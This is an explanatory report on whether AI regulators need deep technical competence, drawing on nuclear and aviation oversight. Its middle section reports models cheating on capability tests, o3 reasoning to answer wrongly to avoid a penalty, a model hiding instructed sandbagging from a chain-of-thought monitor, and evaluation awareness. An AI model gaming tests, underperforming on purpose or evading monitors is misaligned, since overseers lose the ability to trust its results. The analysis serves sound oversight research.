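# Do AI regulators need deep technical competence? What nuclear and aviation regulation show

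## What does a safety regulator do, and what does technical competence mean?

A safety regulator is a public body that decides whether a dangerous technology may be used and on what conditions, and can act against firms that break those conditions. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear power plants. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, approves aircraft designs, airlines and pilots, and also runs air traffic control.

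The bodies that oversee AI are much younger. CAISSI, formerly the AI Safety Institute and then CAISI, is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests the most capable models but has no power to regulate. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. None of the three licenses models before release the way the NRC licenses reactors.

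All these bodies oversee firms whose engineers know the technology better than most officials do. Technical competence here means a regulator's ability to judge a firm's safety evidence independently. How much competence a regulator needs depends first on what it has to do.

### The regulator's tasks

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set out the job of a nuclear safety regulator in *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2016). The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, divides aviation oversight into eight "critical elements", from basic legislation to the resolution of safety problems, and audits its member states against them. The auditors use a list of standard questions, 790 in the edition used from 2022 to 2024, and a state's score is the percentage of applicable questions it satisfies. The average scores in ICAO's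 *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* roughly indicate which tasks governments find hard.

A safety regulator's first job is to write rules. The NRC's main rules for power plants are in Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the FAA's for airliners are in Part 25 of Title 14. One of the FAA's rules requires that a full cabin can be emptied within 90 seconds using no more than half the emergency exits. To set a limit like that, somebody at the regulator has to know how fast a cabin fire becomes lethal. The regulator also has to keep the rules up to date. About a third of ICAO's member states struggle to amend their aviation law and regulations in good time, which ICAO attributes partly to a shortage of qualified people.

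Licensing means reviewing a firm's case that its design meets the rules. Under the IAEA standard quoted on the agency's *regulatory framework* page, a nuclear regulator weighs information from the operator or vendor, from its own work and from elsewhere, before it authorises a plant and again over the plant's lifetime. The depth of the review should match the radiation risk. This is demanding in practice because officials have to judge where the danger lies before they have gone through the details.

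Inspectors then compare how the plant or airline runs with how it is described on paper. They need to know what normal operation looks like so they can notice an odd valve setting or a maintenance log that is too tidy. In aviation, the duty extends to outsiders whom the regulator has designated to do oversight on its behalf. ICAO adds that a state that delegates such work still needs enough staff of its own to deal with the delegated body and process what it sends back.

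After an accident or a near miss (an event that could have caused harm if one more thing had gone wrong), investigators look for the cause. In aviation, many countries give this task to a separate body so that it can expose the regulator's own mistakes. Investigators need broad knowledge because the cause may lie in metal, software, training or weather. Accident investigation had the lowest average score of the eight areas that ICAO audited, at 56.1% at the end of 2024, compared with 82.5% for the airworthiness of aircraft. Part of that gap may be because ICAO added investigation to its audits in 2005, six years after airworthiness. But its auditors also found that many states lack adequate law, procedures, staff and money for the work.

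The last task is enforcement, which ranges from a warning letter to a fine to withdrawing permission to operate. Officials need to know how serious a fault is and whether the firm's remedy will fix it. A regulator that grounds a fleet over something trivial imposes a large cost and will find it harder to ground one next time. It has evidently been easier for states to pass basic aviation laws than to resolve the safety problems they have found. They score 78.3% on the first and only 57.1% on the second.

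Fines are a poor guide to how strict an agency is. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) searched US federal agencies for models an AI regulator might study. Among the largest fines each agency has imposed since 2000, those on companies now in the S&P 500 share index came to about $55 million for the NRC, $460 million for the FAA and $36.8 billion for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They note that the Food and Drug Administration generally compels companies to stop selling dangerous products instead of fining them. The NRC and the FAA can similarly close a plant or ground an aircraft, which stops it from earning money.

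### Information asymmetry and capture

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party knows more than the other. In safety regulation, the firm knows more than the regulator about its technology and its own failures. For example, an engine maker's staff see every run on the test bench, including the ones they cut short, while the regulator's staff see a report.

The gap in expertise between regulators and industry may be unusually wide for AI. Von Knebel argues in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, that almost all the expertise a regulator needs is inside the firms it would oversee. Governments cannot match the firms' salaries or research budgets, and intellectual property rights protect much of the information. In this account, older regulators could assume that technologies were stable and processes were transparent, but AI regulators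 can assume neither. The contrast is probably too sharp, since reactor vendors and aircraft makers also guard their design data, but the point that AI changes faster is harder to dismiss.

A regulator that depends on the firms it oversees may come to serve their interests instead of the public's, which political scientists call regulatory capture. Von Knebel describes a material form, which works through money and careers, and a cultural form, in which officials come to identify with people in the industry or defer to their status. The brief also follows Daniel Carpenter and David Moss in distinguishing strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, in which regulation still does some good but much less than it could.

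Money can create this dependence even without bribery. In *New rules?*, an Ada Lovelace Institute study of three British regulatory regimes, Davies and Smakman (2024) found that the country's medicines regulator gets most of its funding from industry and has had its public funding cut. Some interviewees thought such fees gave companies leverage. Underfunding also makes it hard for regulators to keep staff whom industry can pay more, and the resulting "revolving door" of staff between regulators and firms can make relations too close.

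The evidence on how the prospect of an industry job affects regulators is mixed. Some studies that von Knebel cites found that firms often prefer to hire officials who were tougher than average, so hoping for a later job in industry can give officials a reason to become good at regulating. But the same brief also cites evidence that commissioners who went on to industry jobs grew more favourable to industry in their last year in office.

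Capture by information is the form of capture most directly related to technical competence. A firm can overwhelm officials with complex material or give them only a selection of what it has. Suppose a manufacturer tests a part ten times and submits only the eight tests that went well. Every page of the submission may be true, and an honest regulator with no ties to the firm will still approve the part. Rules on gifts and later jobs in industry don't prevent this. Someone has to notice that two tests are missing and have the right to ask for them.

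### Why regulators fail

When a regulator fails to prevent an accident, the simplest explanation is that it did not know about the danger, either because its staff lacked the training to see it or because the firm had not told them about it. In that case, more staff, better data or more research may help.

In other cases the regulator understood the problem but was not independent enough to act, and hiring more engineers would not fix that. Pressure can come from government as well as industry. Davies and Smakman describe a proposal to let the British Treasury make, amend or revoke the financial regulators' rules. The government dropped it after scrutiny in Parliament. They are also wary of laws that require a safety regulator to promote growth or competitiveness as a secondary aim. Some experts they interviewed believed that such an objective had shifted the medicines regulator's focus from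 patient safety towards companies' needs.

A regulator may also have the knowledge and the will to act but lack the legal power. The UK's Climate Change Committee is close to a pure example, although it advises and monitors rather than regulates. Its members are senior scientists and researchers whom civil servants and industry trust, and it can show publicly that the government is missing its emissions targets. The government faces no formal sanction for missing them, though citizens can go to court. On AI, Davies and Smakman argued in October 2024 that the British bodies, including UK AISI, needed new powers, resources and a statutory basis. In aviation, ICAO has long addressed part of this problem by requiring national law to give inspectors access to aircraft, facilities, staff and records.

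A regulator can lack knowledge, independence or power, and each problem needs a different remedy, but accident reports do not always distinguish them. The problems also worsen one another. An agency short of expert staff relies on the firm's own analysis, and after some years it may have little independent judgement left. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Fukushima accident both involved more than one of these problems.

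### Four levels of technical competence

A regulator's "expertise" can mean very different things. The four levels below are reading a firm's evidence, questioning it, repeating the firm's tests and doing original research. This division is the report's own and doesn't come from any agency or standard.

One example from a power plant can show all four. Suppose a large cooling pipe breaks. Emergency pumps must then refill the reactor before the fuel overheats. US rules limit the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel, called cladding, to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius) in such an accident. The operator submits a calculation to show that the cladding will stay below this limit.

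An official who can read the evidence follows the calculation, checks that it covers the accidents listed in the rules, and confirms that the result is under 2,200 degrees. This catches gaps and contradictions, but not a wrong assumption that the operator has applied consistently.

Questioning goes further than this. The official asks why the calculation has the pumps reaching full flow within thirty seconds when the plant's own test log contains slower starts. To do this, the official needs to know how such calculations usually go wrong and be able to tell a real answer from one that only sounds convincing, but doesn't need a laboratory.

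To repeat the test, the regulator's staff or contractors enter the plant's dimensions into their own computer model and simulate the same pipe break. If the temperature they calculate differs from the operator's, somebody has to explain the difference. The regulator needs software, people to run it, and the operator's design data, so it still depends partly on the operator.

A regulator that does original research asks its own questions instead of accepting the firm's. Its scientists heat real fuel tubes in a laboratory to learn when the metal turns brittle, and they may find that the 2,200-degree limit is itself wrong for some kinds of fuel. Original research is the most expensive of the four abilities and the most likely to reveal a hazard that nobody in the industry has looked for.

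An agency rarely has the same level of technical competence in every area. It may be able to repeat a structural test but only read the firm's file on software. More competence is not always better, since a laboratory costs money that could pay for inspectors. But a regulator that does its own research depends less on what the firm chooses to show than one that only reads the firm's files. Von Knebel argues that the capacity to evaluate claims independently, do original research and keep other sources of expertise is crucial to a regulator's bargaining position. The argument is plausible, though the brief does not measure how much of that capacity is enough.

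### Attempts to measure expertise

Researchers have had to compare regulators by what they can count. Anderson-Samways and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, used federal personnel data from March 2023 to calculate the share of each agency's staff with a doctorate. The table gives some of their results.

| US agency | Staff with a doctorate or higher |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve System (banking) | 19.22% |
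| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (safety at nuclear weapons sites) | 13.16% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 12.80% |
| Federal Communications Commission | 8.23% |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 8.15% |
| Department of Energy | 6.35% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 2.99% |
| Federal Aviation Administration | no figure |

Anderson-Samways and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses outside experts, such as members of advisory panels. An agency that buys its analysis from national laboratories will look less expert than it is. The measure also doesn't show which agency could better judge a particular technology, such as a reactor, and the communications regulator scores level with the nuclear one. An engineer with twenty years in a control room but no doctorate adds nothing to the score. As a check, Anderson-Samways and colleagues asked five specialists in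 US regulation which agencies make particularly strong use of internal or external expertise. Three named the EPA and two the Food and Drug Administration. Nobody named the NRC or the FAA, but five people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The study offers its rankings only as a way to pick cases for closer research.

ICAO's measure is closer to the work regulators do. One of its eight critical elements is "qualified technical personnel". Across 159 states, the average score on this element rose from 48.5% in 2014, when it was the lowest of the eight, to 63.2% in 2024, the largest rise of any element. In western and central Africa, it rose from 34.5% to 61%. A state can meet the underlying standard by setting minimum qualifications for its technical staff, training them at the start and at intervals, and keeping training records, even if its inspectors have never challenged a manufacturer's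 calculation.

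## What does a sharp question about an AI system look like?

Frontier developers (companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) usually rely on evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, to argue that a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's most capable released model, contains several such arguments. OpenAI has its own scale of dangerous capabilities, with thresholds at "High" and "Critical". It rates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity but below High in "AI self-improvement", broadly the ability to take over AI research.

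Suppose a developer sends a regulator a simpler claim of the same kind. Its new model completed 48 of 100 AI research tasks, and the developer set the danger threshold at 60, so it reports that the model is below the threshold. An official who can only read the evidence will confirm that 48 is less than 60 and that the tasks cover the right danger. A sharp question is one whose answer could show that the model belongs on the other side of the threshold. The NRC sends licence applicants written questions about their safety evidence, and an AI regulator could do the same.

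What officials can check depends on their access to the model as well as their skill. With output-only access, they can send the model requests and see its answers, as a customer can. With logs and reasoning traces, they can follow each step the model took, including its chain of thought (the text it generates while working out what to do). With access to internals, they can examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the values it computes as it runs. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), call output-only tests "black-box" and tests with deeper access "gray-box" or "white-box". After comparing nine auditing regimes in other industries, they recommended that public bodies take a direct part in the deeper tests, where the information is sensitive and verifying claims takes substantial resources. Private evaluators under public oversight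 could do most of the black-box work.

### How did the testers score the runs?

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had trouble scoring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR gives models software tasks that take people between a few minutes and about a day. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR then works out the length of task a model completes half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. Length here means the time a person would need, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task much sooner.

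GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests, where cheating means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software, and its estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored the runs with cheating.

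| How METR treated cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data on several long tasks, and the suite had few long tasks to begin with. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

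METR's usual rule is reasonable, since a model that copies an answer has not shown that it can do the task. But breaking into a hidden test is also an ability, and possibly a dangerous one. The usual rule also gives the lowest estimate, so it is the least cautious choice for judging whether a model is below a danger threshold. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

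In the invented case, if the model cheated on 14 of the 52 tasks scored as failures, counting those as successes would raise its score from 48 to 62. An official at the second level of competence (questioning) would think to ask how many runs the developer had failed for cheating. The regulator's staff can check the answer by rescoring the existing runs, which is a modest form of the third level (repeating the test) because they don't have to run the model again. They need the logs, and preferably the chain of thought, because a copied solution can look the same as one the model worked out itself.

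### What software surrounded the model?

A language model only turns text into more text. To act as an agent that plans and carries out a series of steps, it needs software that gives it information, runs the tools it calls and determines how much of its earlier work it can still see. Researchers call this software a harness or scaffold. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the harness as part of what is being tested, since a restrictive one can lower a capable model's score.

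The choice of harness can change a model's score by a very large amount. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the same model, both released on the same day in September 2026. On the standard harness, where Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7%. On a harness that used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, its best score was 99.9%. Astra scored 96.7% on the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

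OpenAI had already found the likely reason while investigating poor results from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Changing these two settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

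It is easy to compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits that it made the same mistake.

ARC Prize defends both tests. The standard harness compares models on equal terms, and the other test measures what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. The second is usually more relevant to a danger threshold, because customers get those features and a determined attacker might build something better. A developer also has a commercial reason to look for settings that improve its puzzle scores, but much less reason to look for ones that would push a model over a danger threshold.

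So the official asks the developer whether it ran the 100 tasks on the harness it sells to customers, and what results it got on other harnesses. Asking this takes the second level of competence. To check the answer, the regulator has to repeat the test on more than one harness. Output-only access is enough, since the harness is outside the model, but the testing can be expensive. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on each of two harnesses, and the listed costs of the twelve runs total about $360,000.

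### Is the test itself sound?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems used to compare models. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, all taken from real faults in 12 open-source software projects. The model receives a description of the fault and the code from before it was repaired, and it succeeds if its own repair passes a set of hidden tests. When OpenAI created this version in 2024, it paid for three experts to review each of 1,699 candidate problems.

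In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a new audit of 138 problems that one of the company's older models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some checks required details that the description had left out. For example, one required a function with a particular name, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Other checks covered repairs that nobody had asked the model to make.

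OpenAI found faults in 82 of the 138 problems it audited, or 59.4%. It had chosen problems that a model had struggled with, so that rate can't be assumed to hold for the whole benchmark. But those 82 problems alone are about 16% of the full 500, so a model that had never seen the answers would have found it hard to score much above 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

OpenAI also found contamination, which means that models had seen test problems or their solutions during training. Every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, while faulty checks make it look less capable, so a regulator assessing a claim that a model is *below* a threshold should probably worry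 more about faulty checks. If 20 of the 52 failures in the invented case came from broken tasks, the model completed 48 of the 80 working tasks, or 60%, which puts it on the threshold.

Epoch AI, an outside research organisation, agrees and rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. A sound replacement has been difficult to find. OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. It also warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe.

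A regulator needs only the second level of competence to ask who has examined the failed tasks. Finding the faults is closer to the fourth level, original research, because the auditors have to question the test itself, not just rerun it. The regulator needs the problems, the answer key and the model's attempts. It can look for contamination with access only to the model's outputs, as OpenAI did with other companies' models, but the training data would give a firmer answer.

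### Which model did the developer test, and how hard did it try?

Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full ability, for example by improving its instructions, adding tools or training it further. OpenAI says its evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better elicitation might reveal more.

Refusals are a simple example. Developers train their released models to decline dangerous requests, and a model that declines a test question gets no marks for it even if it knows the answer. OpenAI therefore reports a second score on its biology tests, counting every refusal as a success. These are Astra's results on three of them:

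| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |

The adjustment doesn't change the verdict on the first two tests. On the third, which has 60 questions, it moves Astra from well below the threshold to well above it, a gap equivalent to 16 refusals. The true figure is presumably in between, since Astra would not have answered every refused question correctly. OpenAI published both scores and treats the model as High in biology. A less candid developer could have published only the 63.33% without saying anything false.

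It also matters which version was tested. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deceptive behaviour, evaluated a "near-final" version of Astra. METR had both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual refusals. Someone who steals a model or gets round its safety training can use abilities that are blocked in the version on sale.

Testers can also stop too early, since a low limit on how much text an agent can process gives a low score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite cybersecurity tests in which agents kept improving as testers raised that limit by orders of magnitude.

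Asking about the version requires only the first level of competence, since an official can compare the name in the test report with the name of the product. Asking about refusals and budgets requires the second. To check the answers, the regulator's own testers have to try to beat the developer's score of 48. They can start by repeating the test with better instructions, which requires output-only access to a version that doesn't refuse. Training the model further on the dangerous task is original research, and it requires the model's weights or the developer's help.

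### Could the model tell that it was in a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that can do this might behave better in the test than in real use, or worse if it takes the situation for a simulation without consequences. In a capability test, the main worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Kirgis and colleagues quote OpenAI's o3 model reasoning that it should answer physics questions wrongly because too good a result would bring a penalty.

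Researchers have measured evaluation awareness at all three levels of access. With output-only access, they can show a model transcripts and ask which came from tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts. It measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. The exact figures depend partly on the material, because the models tended to take conversations written by Anthropic's Claude models for real use. The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted.

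Reasoning traces give some evidence on that. When Apollo tested Astra at its highest reasoning effort, the model mentioned in 50.6% of samples that it might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence either way. In OpenAI's own simulation of employees' coding work, the rate was 9.6%, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra committed 53% fewer serious violations than Sol, and about 57% fewer excluding cases where either model mentioned a test. This is evidence that awareness of being tested doesn't explain the whole improvement, but it cannot rule out awareness that the models didn't express.

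Researchers need access to a model's internals to look for unspoken awareness. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the values the model computes as it runs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model had so often mentioned being tested that the results weren't reliable.

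It is less clear how much awareness changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's awareness changed its safety-relevant behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. It also cites an experiment in which adding or removing spoken awareness had little or no effect on the answers of models with public weights.

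Sandbagging may also be hard to catch. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought detected this less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment shows that it can hide sandbagging, but not that it would do so uninstructed. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging if Astra attempted it.

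An official needs the second level of competence to ask whether the 48 might be deliberate, and must follow recent research to know that the question is serious. Nobody has a settled method for answering it, so checking takes the fourth level. METR argues that outsiders cannot tell from an ordinary pre-release evaluation whether models are simply learning to evade a developer's monitoring. They would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

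### Did anyone examine the steps as well as the final answer?

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the example of a tester who checks only whether an agent's flight booking is correct, in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The agent passes even if it made a huge mistake along the way. In tests that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, customer-service agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

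Kapoor and his co-authors recommend log analysis, the systematic study of what an agent was given, what it did and how the test graded it. They tried it on a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. They used AI models to search the logs of 13 agents for suspicious failures, then checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In some, for instance, the answer key contradicted the airline policy the agent had to follow. The researchers scored agents by the share of tasks they completed in all five attempts. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

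The logs also contained evidence of dangers that were not apparent from the scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but simulated customers were about four times as likely to persuade GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's rules.

One objection is that designers should build better benchmarks instead. Kirgis and colleagues reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find, and the repeated problems with coding benchmarks support this. Another objection is that log analysis has the same weakness as the tests, since it often relies on AI models as judges and long logs are expensive to process. Kirgis and colleagues answer that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is easier than carrying out the task, and that people can check a sample of the judgements. That seems reasonable for faults like a wrong refund, but less so for a model that has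 learned to keep incriminating reasoning out of its logs.

Even an official at the first level can ask whether anyone read the logs of the 100 tasks. Interpreting the logs takes someone at the second level, who can tell a real failure from a broken task and notice when a "success" involved, say, switching off a safeguard. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, by Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, sets out a method evaluators can use to check whether a test worked as intended. This is one of the cheaper checks because the regulator doesn't have to run the model again.

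Answering a sharp question requires the logs, and evaluators don't always get complete ones. When UK AISI tested Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cyberattacks. Apollo could see Astra's chain of thought for two days and couldn't see GPT-5.6 Sol's at all, so it had to use an older model for comparison. Kirgis and colleagues expect developers to object that logs expose trade secrets, private data and test answers, so they propose redacting the logs and giving independent evaluators restricted access. Evaluators would still need the developer's consent unless a regulator had the legal power to demand the logs.

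## How do nuclear power regulators build and keep expertise?

Part of NRC engineers' job is to ask this kind of question about reactors, and new inspectors have up to two years to learn how. The agency oversees about 95 power reactors. It had 2,477 employees in June 2026, according to figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, cited in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026). The NRC asked Congress for $892.3 million for the 2027 financial year, roughly 8% less than it received for 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026).

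International rules give little guidance on how large a nuclear regulator should be. The IAEA's 2016 standard, GSR Part 1, sets no minimum headcount but requires a regulator to employ enough qualified and competent staff for the number and type of facilities it oversees. The regulator must also plan its staffing and have a process for keeping skills up to date. It may take outside advice, but it stays responsible for its decisions. Countries have met the standard in quite different ways.

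### How the NRC trains an inspector

Some NRC recruits have run reactors in the US Navy, some come from the nuclear industry and others join straight from university. Graduates can join through an 18-month apprenticeship, described in the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026). Apprentices take three months of classes, then do three five-month placements in different parts of the agency. In the first three intakes, 71 people completed the apprenticeship, and the NRC planned to take 30 more in July 2026.

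Inspectors then have 24 months to qualify under Inspection Manual Chapter 1245, the NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025). A trainee works through a "journal", a list of courses, reading and supervised tasks that a supervisor signs off one by one. After the basic journal, the trainee can carry out small parts of an inspection under close supervision. The trainee then completes a general journal, followed by one for a speciality such as fire protection, cybersecurity or reactor operations. The NRC's *Reactor Operations Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal* (2023) includes training on how to decide whether a damaged piece of equipment still counts as working.

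Trainees also practise in replica control rooms at the NRC's training centre in Chattanooga, Tennessee, where they learn what operators see when a pump fails or a pipe leaks. The training is specific to a type of reactor, and the agency hasn't always matched it to the job. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders* describes a graduate who did very well on the course for boiling-water reactors. The NRC then sent this recruit to a pressurised-water plant, although it was teaching the course for that type at the same time.

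At the end of the programme, a board of at least three people questions the trainee for about two hours. The trainee's own supervisor can't chair it. The board mostly describes situations at a plant and asks what the trainee would do. Under the manual, it should not spend long on technical facts. The board is therefore testing whether the trainee can question an operator, which even an engineer with an excellent degree may do badly. An outside expert who has not qualified as an inspector can help with an inspection only under a qualified inspector's guidance.

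Since 2025 the manual has included a separate training route for resident inspectors, the NRC employees stationed permanently at a plant. An experienced inspector teaches them each task on the job and judges when they can do it alone. They finish with a practical test under pressure in a simulated setting. Learning on the job probably suits the work better than classroom training, but it depends on enough experienced inspectors being available as mentors.

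### Resident inspectors

The resident inspector scheme began as a trial in 1974 under the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, and the NRC launched the full programme in 1978. The agency generally assigns two inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. According to an NRC background paper, it had about 150 at the end of 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. On an ordinary day, they read the control room's logbook, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the operator has fixed the faults it recorded. Plant workers can also bring safety concerns to them directly.

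Resident inspectors have unusually free access to nuclear plants. According to an early NRC report to Congress, they walk around without an escort and get documents without help. This access makes it much harder for a firm to choose what the regulator sees.

Congress had two concerns about the scheme that remain today. The first was that a single inspector couldn't know enough about every part of a plant, so the NRC used residents as generalists and sent specialists from its regional offices for subjects like welding or radiation protection. The second was that inspectors who spend every day with a plant's staff would begin to adopt the staff's point of view. Residents therefore have to disclose any earlier relationship with plant staff, the NRC discourages them from joining social events with plant employees, and no resident can stay at the same plant for more than seven years.

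The seven-year limit forces inspectors to leave when they know the plant's oddities best. By the late 1990s, the programme was also struggling to keep people. NRC staff told the commissioners that resident inspectors had less experience on average than in the past and that the departure rate had risen in each of the previous four years (NRC, 1997). A permanent presence doesn't guarantee that inspectors will notice a danger. Resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio missed severe corrosion of the reactor lid, which was discovered in 2002.

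### Research, outside experts and fees

Inspectors can question an operator, but repeating its calculations or doing original research takes a different kind of staff. The law that created the NRC also gave it a research office. The office maintains computer programs that simulate accidents and pays national laboratories for much of the work on them. Sandia National Laboratories, for example, develops the program the NRC uses to study melting fuel. The laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power. Some also work for reactor companies, so the NRC has to check its contractors for conflicts of interest.

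Research can show a regulator that its rules rest on a wrong assumption, but the rules may take years to change. Argonne National Laboratory heated cladding from used fuel for the NRC and reported in 2008 that hydrogen absorbed during years of normal operation made the metal brittle sooner than the rules assumed. The NRC's staff concluded that operating plants still had enough margin, and in 2014 the agency proposed a new rule, which it still hadn't adopted ten years later.

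The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gives the commissioners a second opinion. It has up to 15 members, mostly senior engineers and scientists from outside the agency. Congress gave it a legal basis in 1957, and by law it reviews every application to build or operate a power reactor. Its members question both the applicant and the NRC's staff, largely in public, and publish their conclusions.

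Reactor owners and applicants pay for nearly all of this. Congress sets the NRC's budget, and the law requires the agency to recover most of it in fees. The owner of each operating reactor owes roughly $5 million a year, and in 2025 the agency billed ordinary applicants a little over $300 per hour of staff time. A company can't withhold the annual fee to punish a strict inspector, so it has less leverage than it would if funding were voluntary. But hourly billing means every extra question costs the applicant money, and companies complain to Congress about it.

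### How the NRC reviewed a new reactor

At the end of 2016, the American company NuScale applied to the NRC for a design certification for a small reactor that needs no pumps to cool its core. Once the NRC certifies a design, a later applicant for a licence can rely on that approval. The technical review is much like a licence review.

NuScale's application was nearly 12,000 pages long. NRC staff first checked that it was complete enough to review, and accepted it in March 2017. Specialists then divided up the chapters. To check the company's accident calculations, they built their own model of the reactor in TRACE, an NRC program that simulates the flow of water and steam.

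When NRC staff can't reach a conclusion from an application, they send a formal request for additional information. They identify the relevant rule, explain what is missing and ask a specific question. The applicant can reply with a calculation, a test result or a change to the design, and the reply goes on the official record. If the reply doesn't settle the matter, the staff ask again. They can also read an applicant's internal calculations during an audit, but anything they rely on for their decision has to go on the record.

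One of the hardest questions in the NuScale review was about boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps keep the reactor shut down. In some accidents, valves would let steam out of the reactor vessel into a steel container around it. The steam would condense there and run back towards the core. But boron stays behind when water boils, so the returning water would contain very little. In early 2020, the advisory committee warned that this water might restart the chain reaction. NuScale altered the inside of the vessel so that the water would mix better, but the committee still worried that operators trying to recover from an accident could push diluted water into the core.

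In August 2020, the staff published their final safety evaluation, which sets out the evidence and reasoning for each conclusion. They accepted the altered design but left a few issues, including the stability of the steam generators, for whoever applied to build a plant to resolve. The committee could not stop the approval, but it influenced the design because its members understood the physics well enough to find a sequence of events that mattered, and because the company had to answer them in public. The review took three and a half years from the acceptance of the application, which critics of the NRC see as a sign of excessive caution.

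### How risk calculations help both sides to disagree

Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely an accident is. They list the events that could start one, work out which safety systems would then have to fail, and multiply the probabilities along each path. The sum over all paths to damaged fuel is the plant's core damage frequency. The NRC uses a frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor per year as a benchmark.

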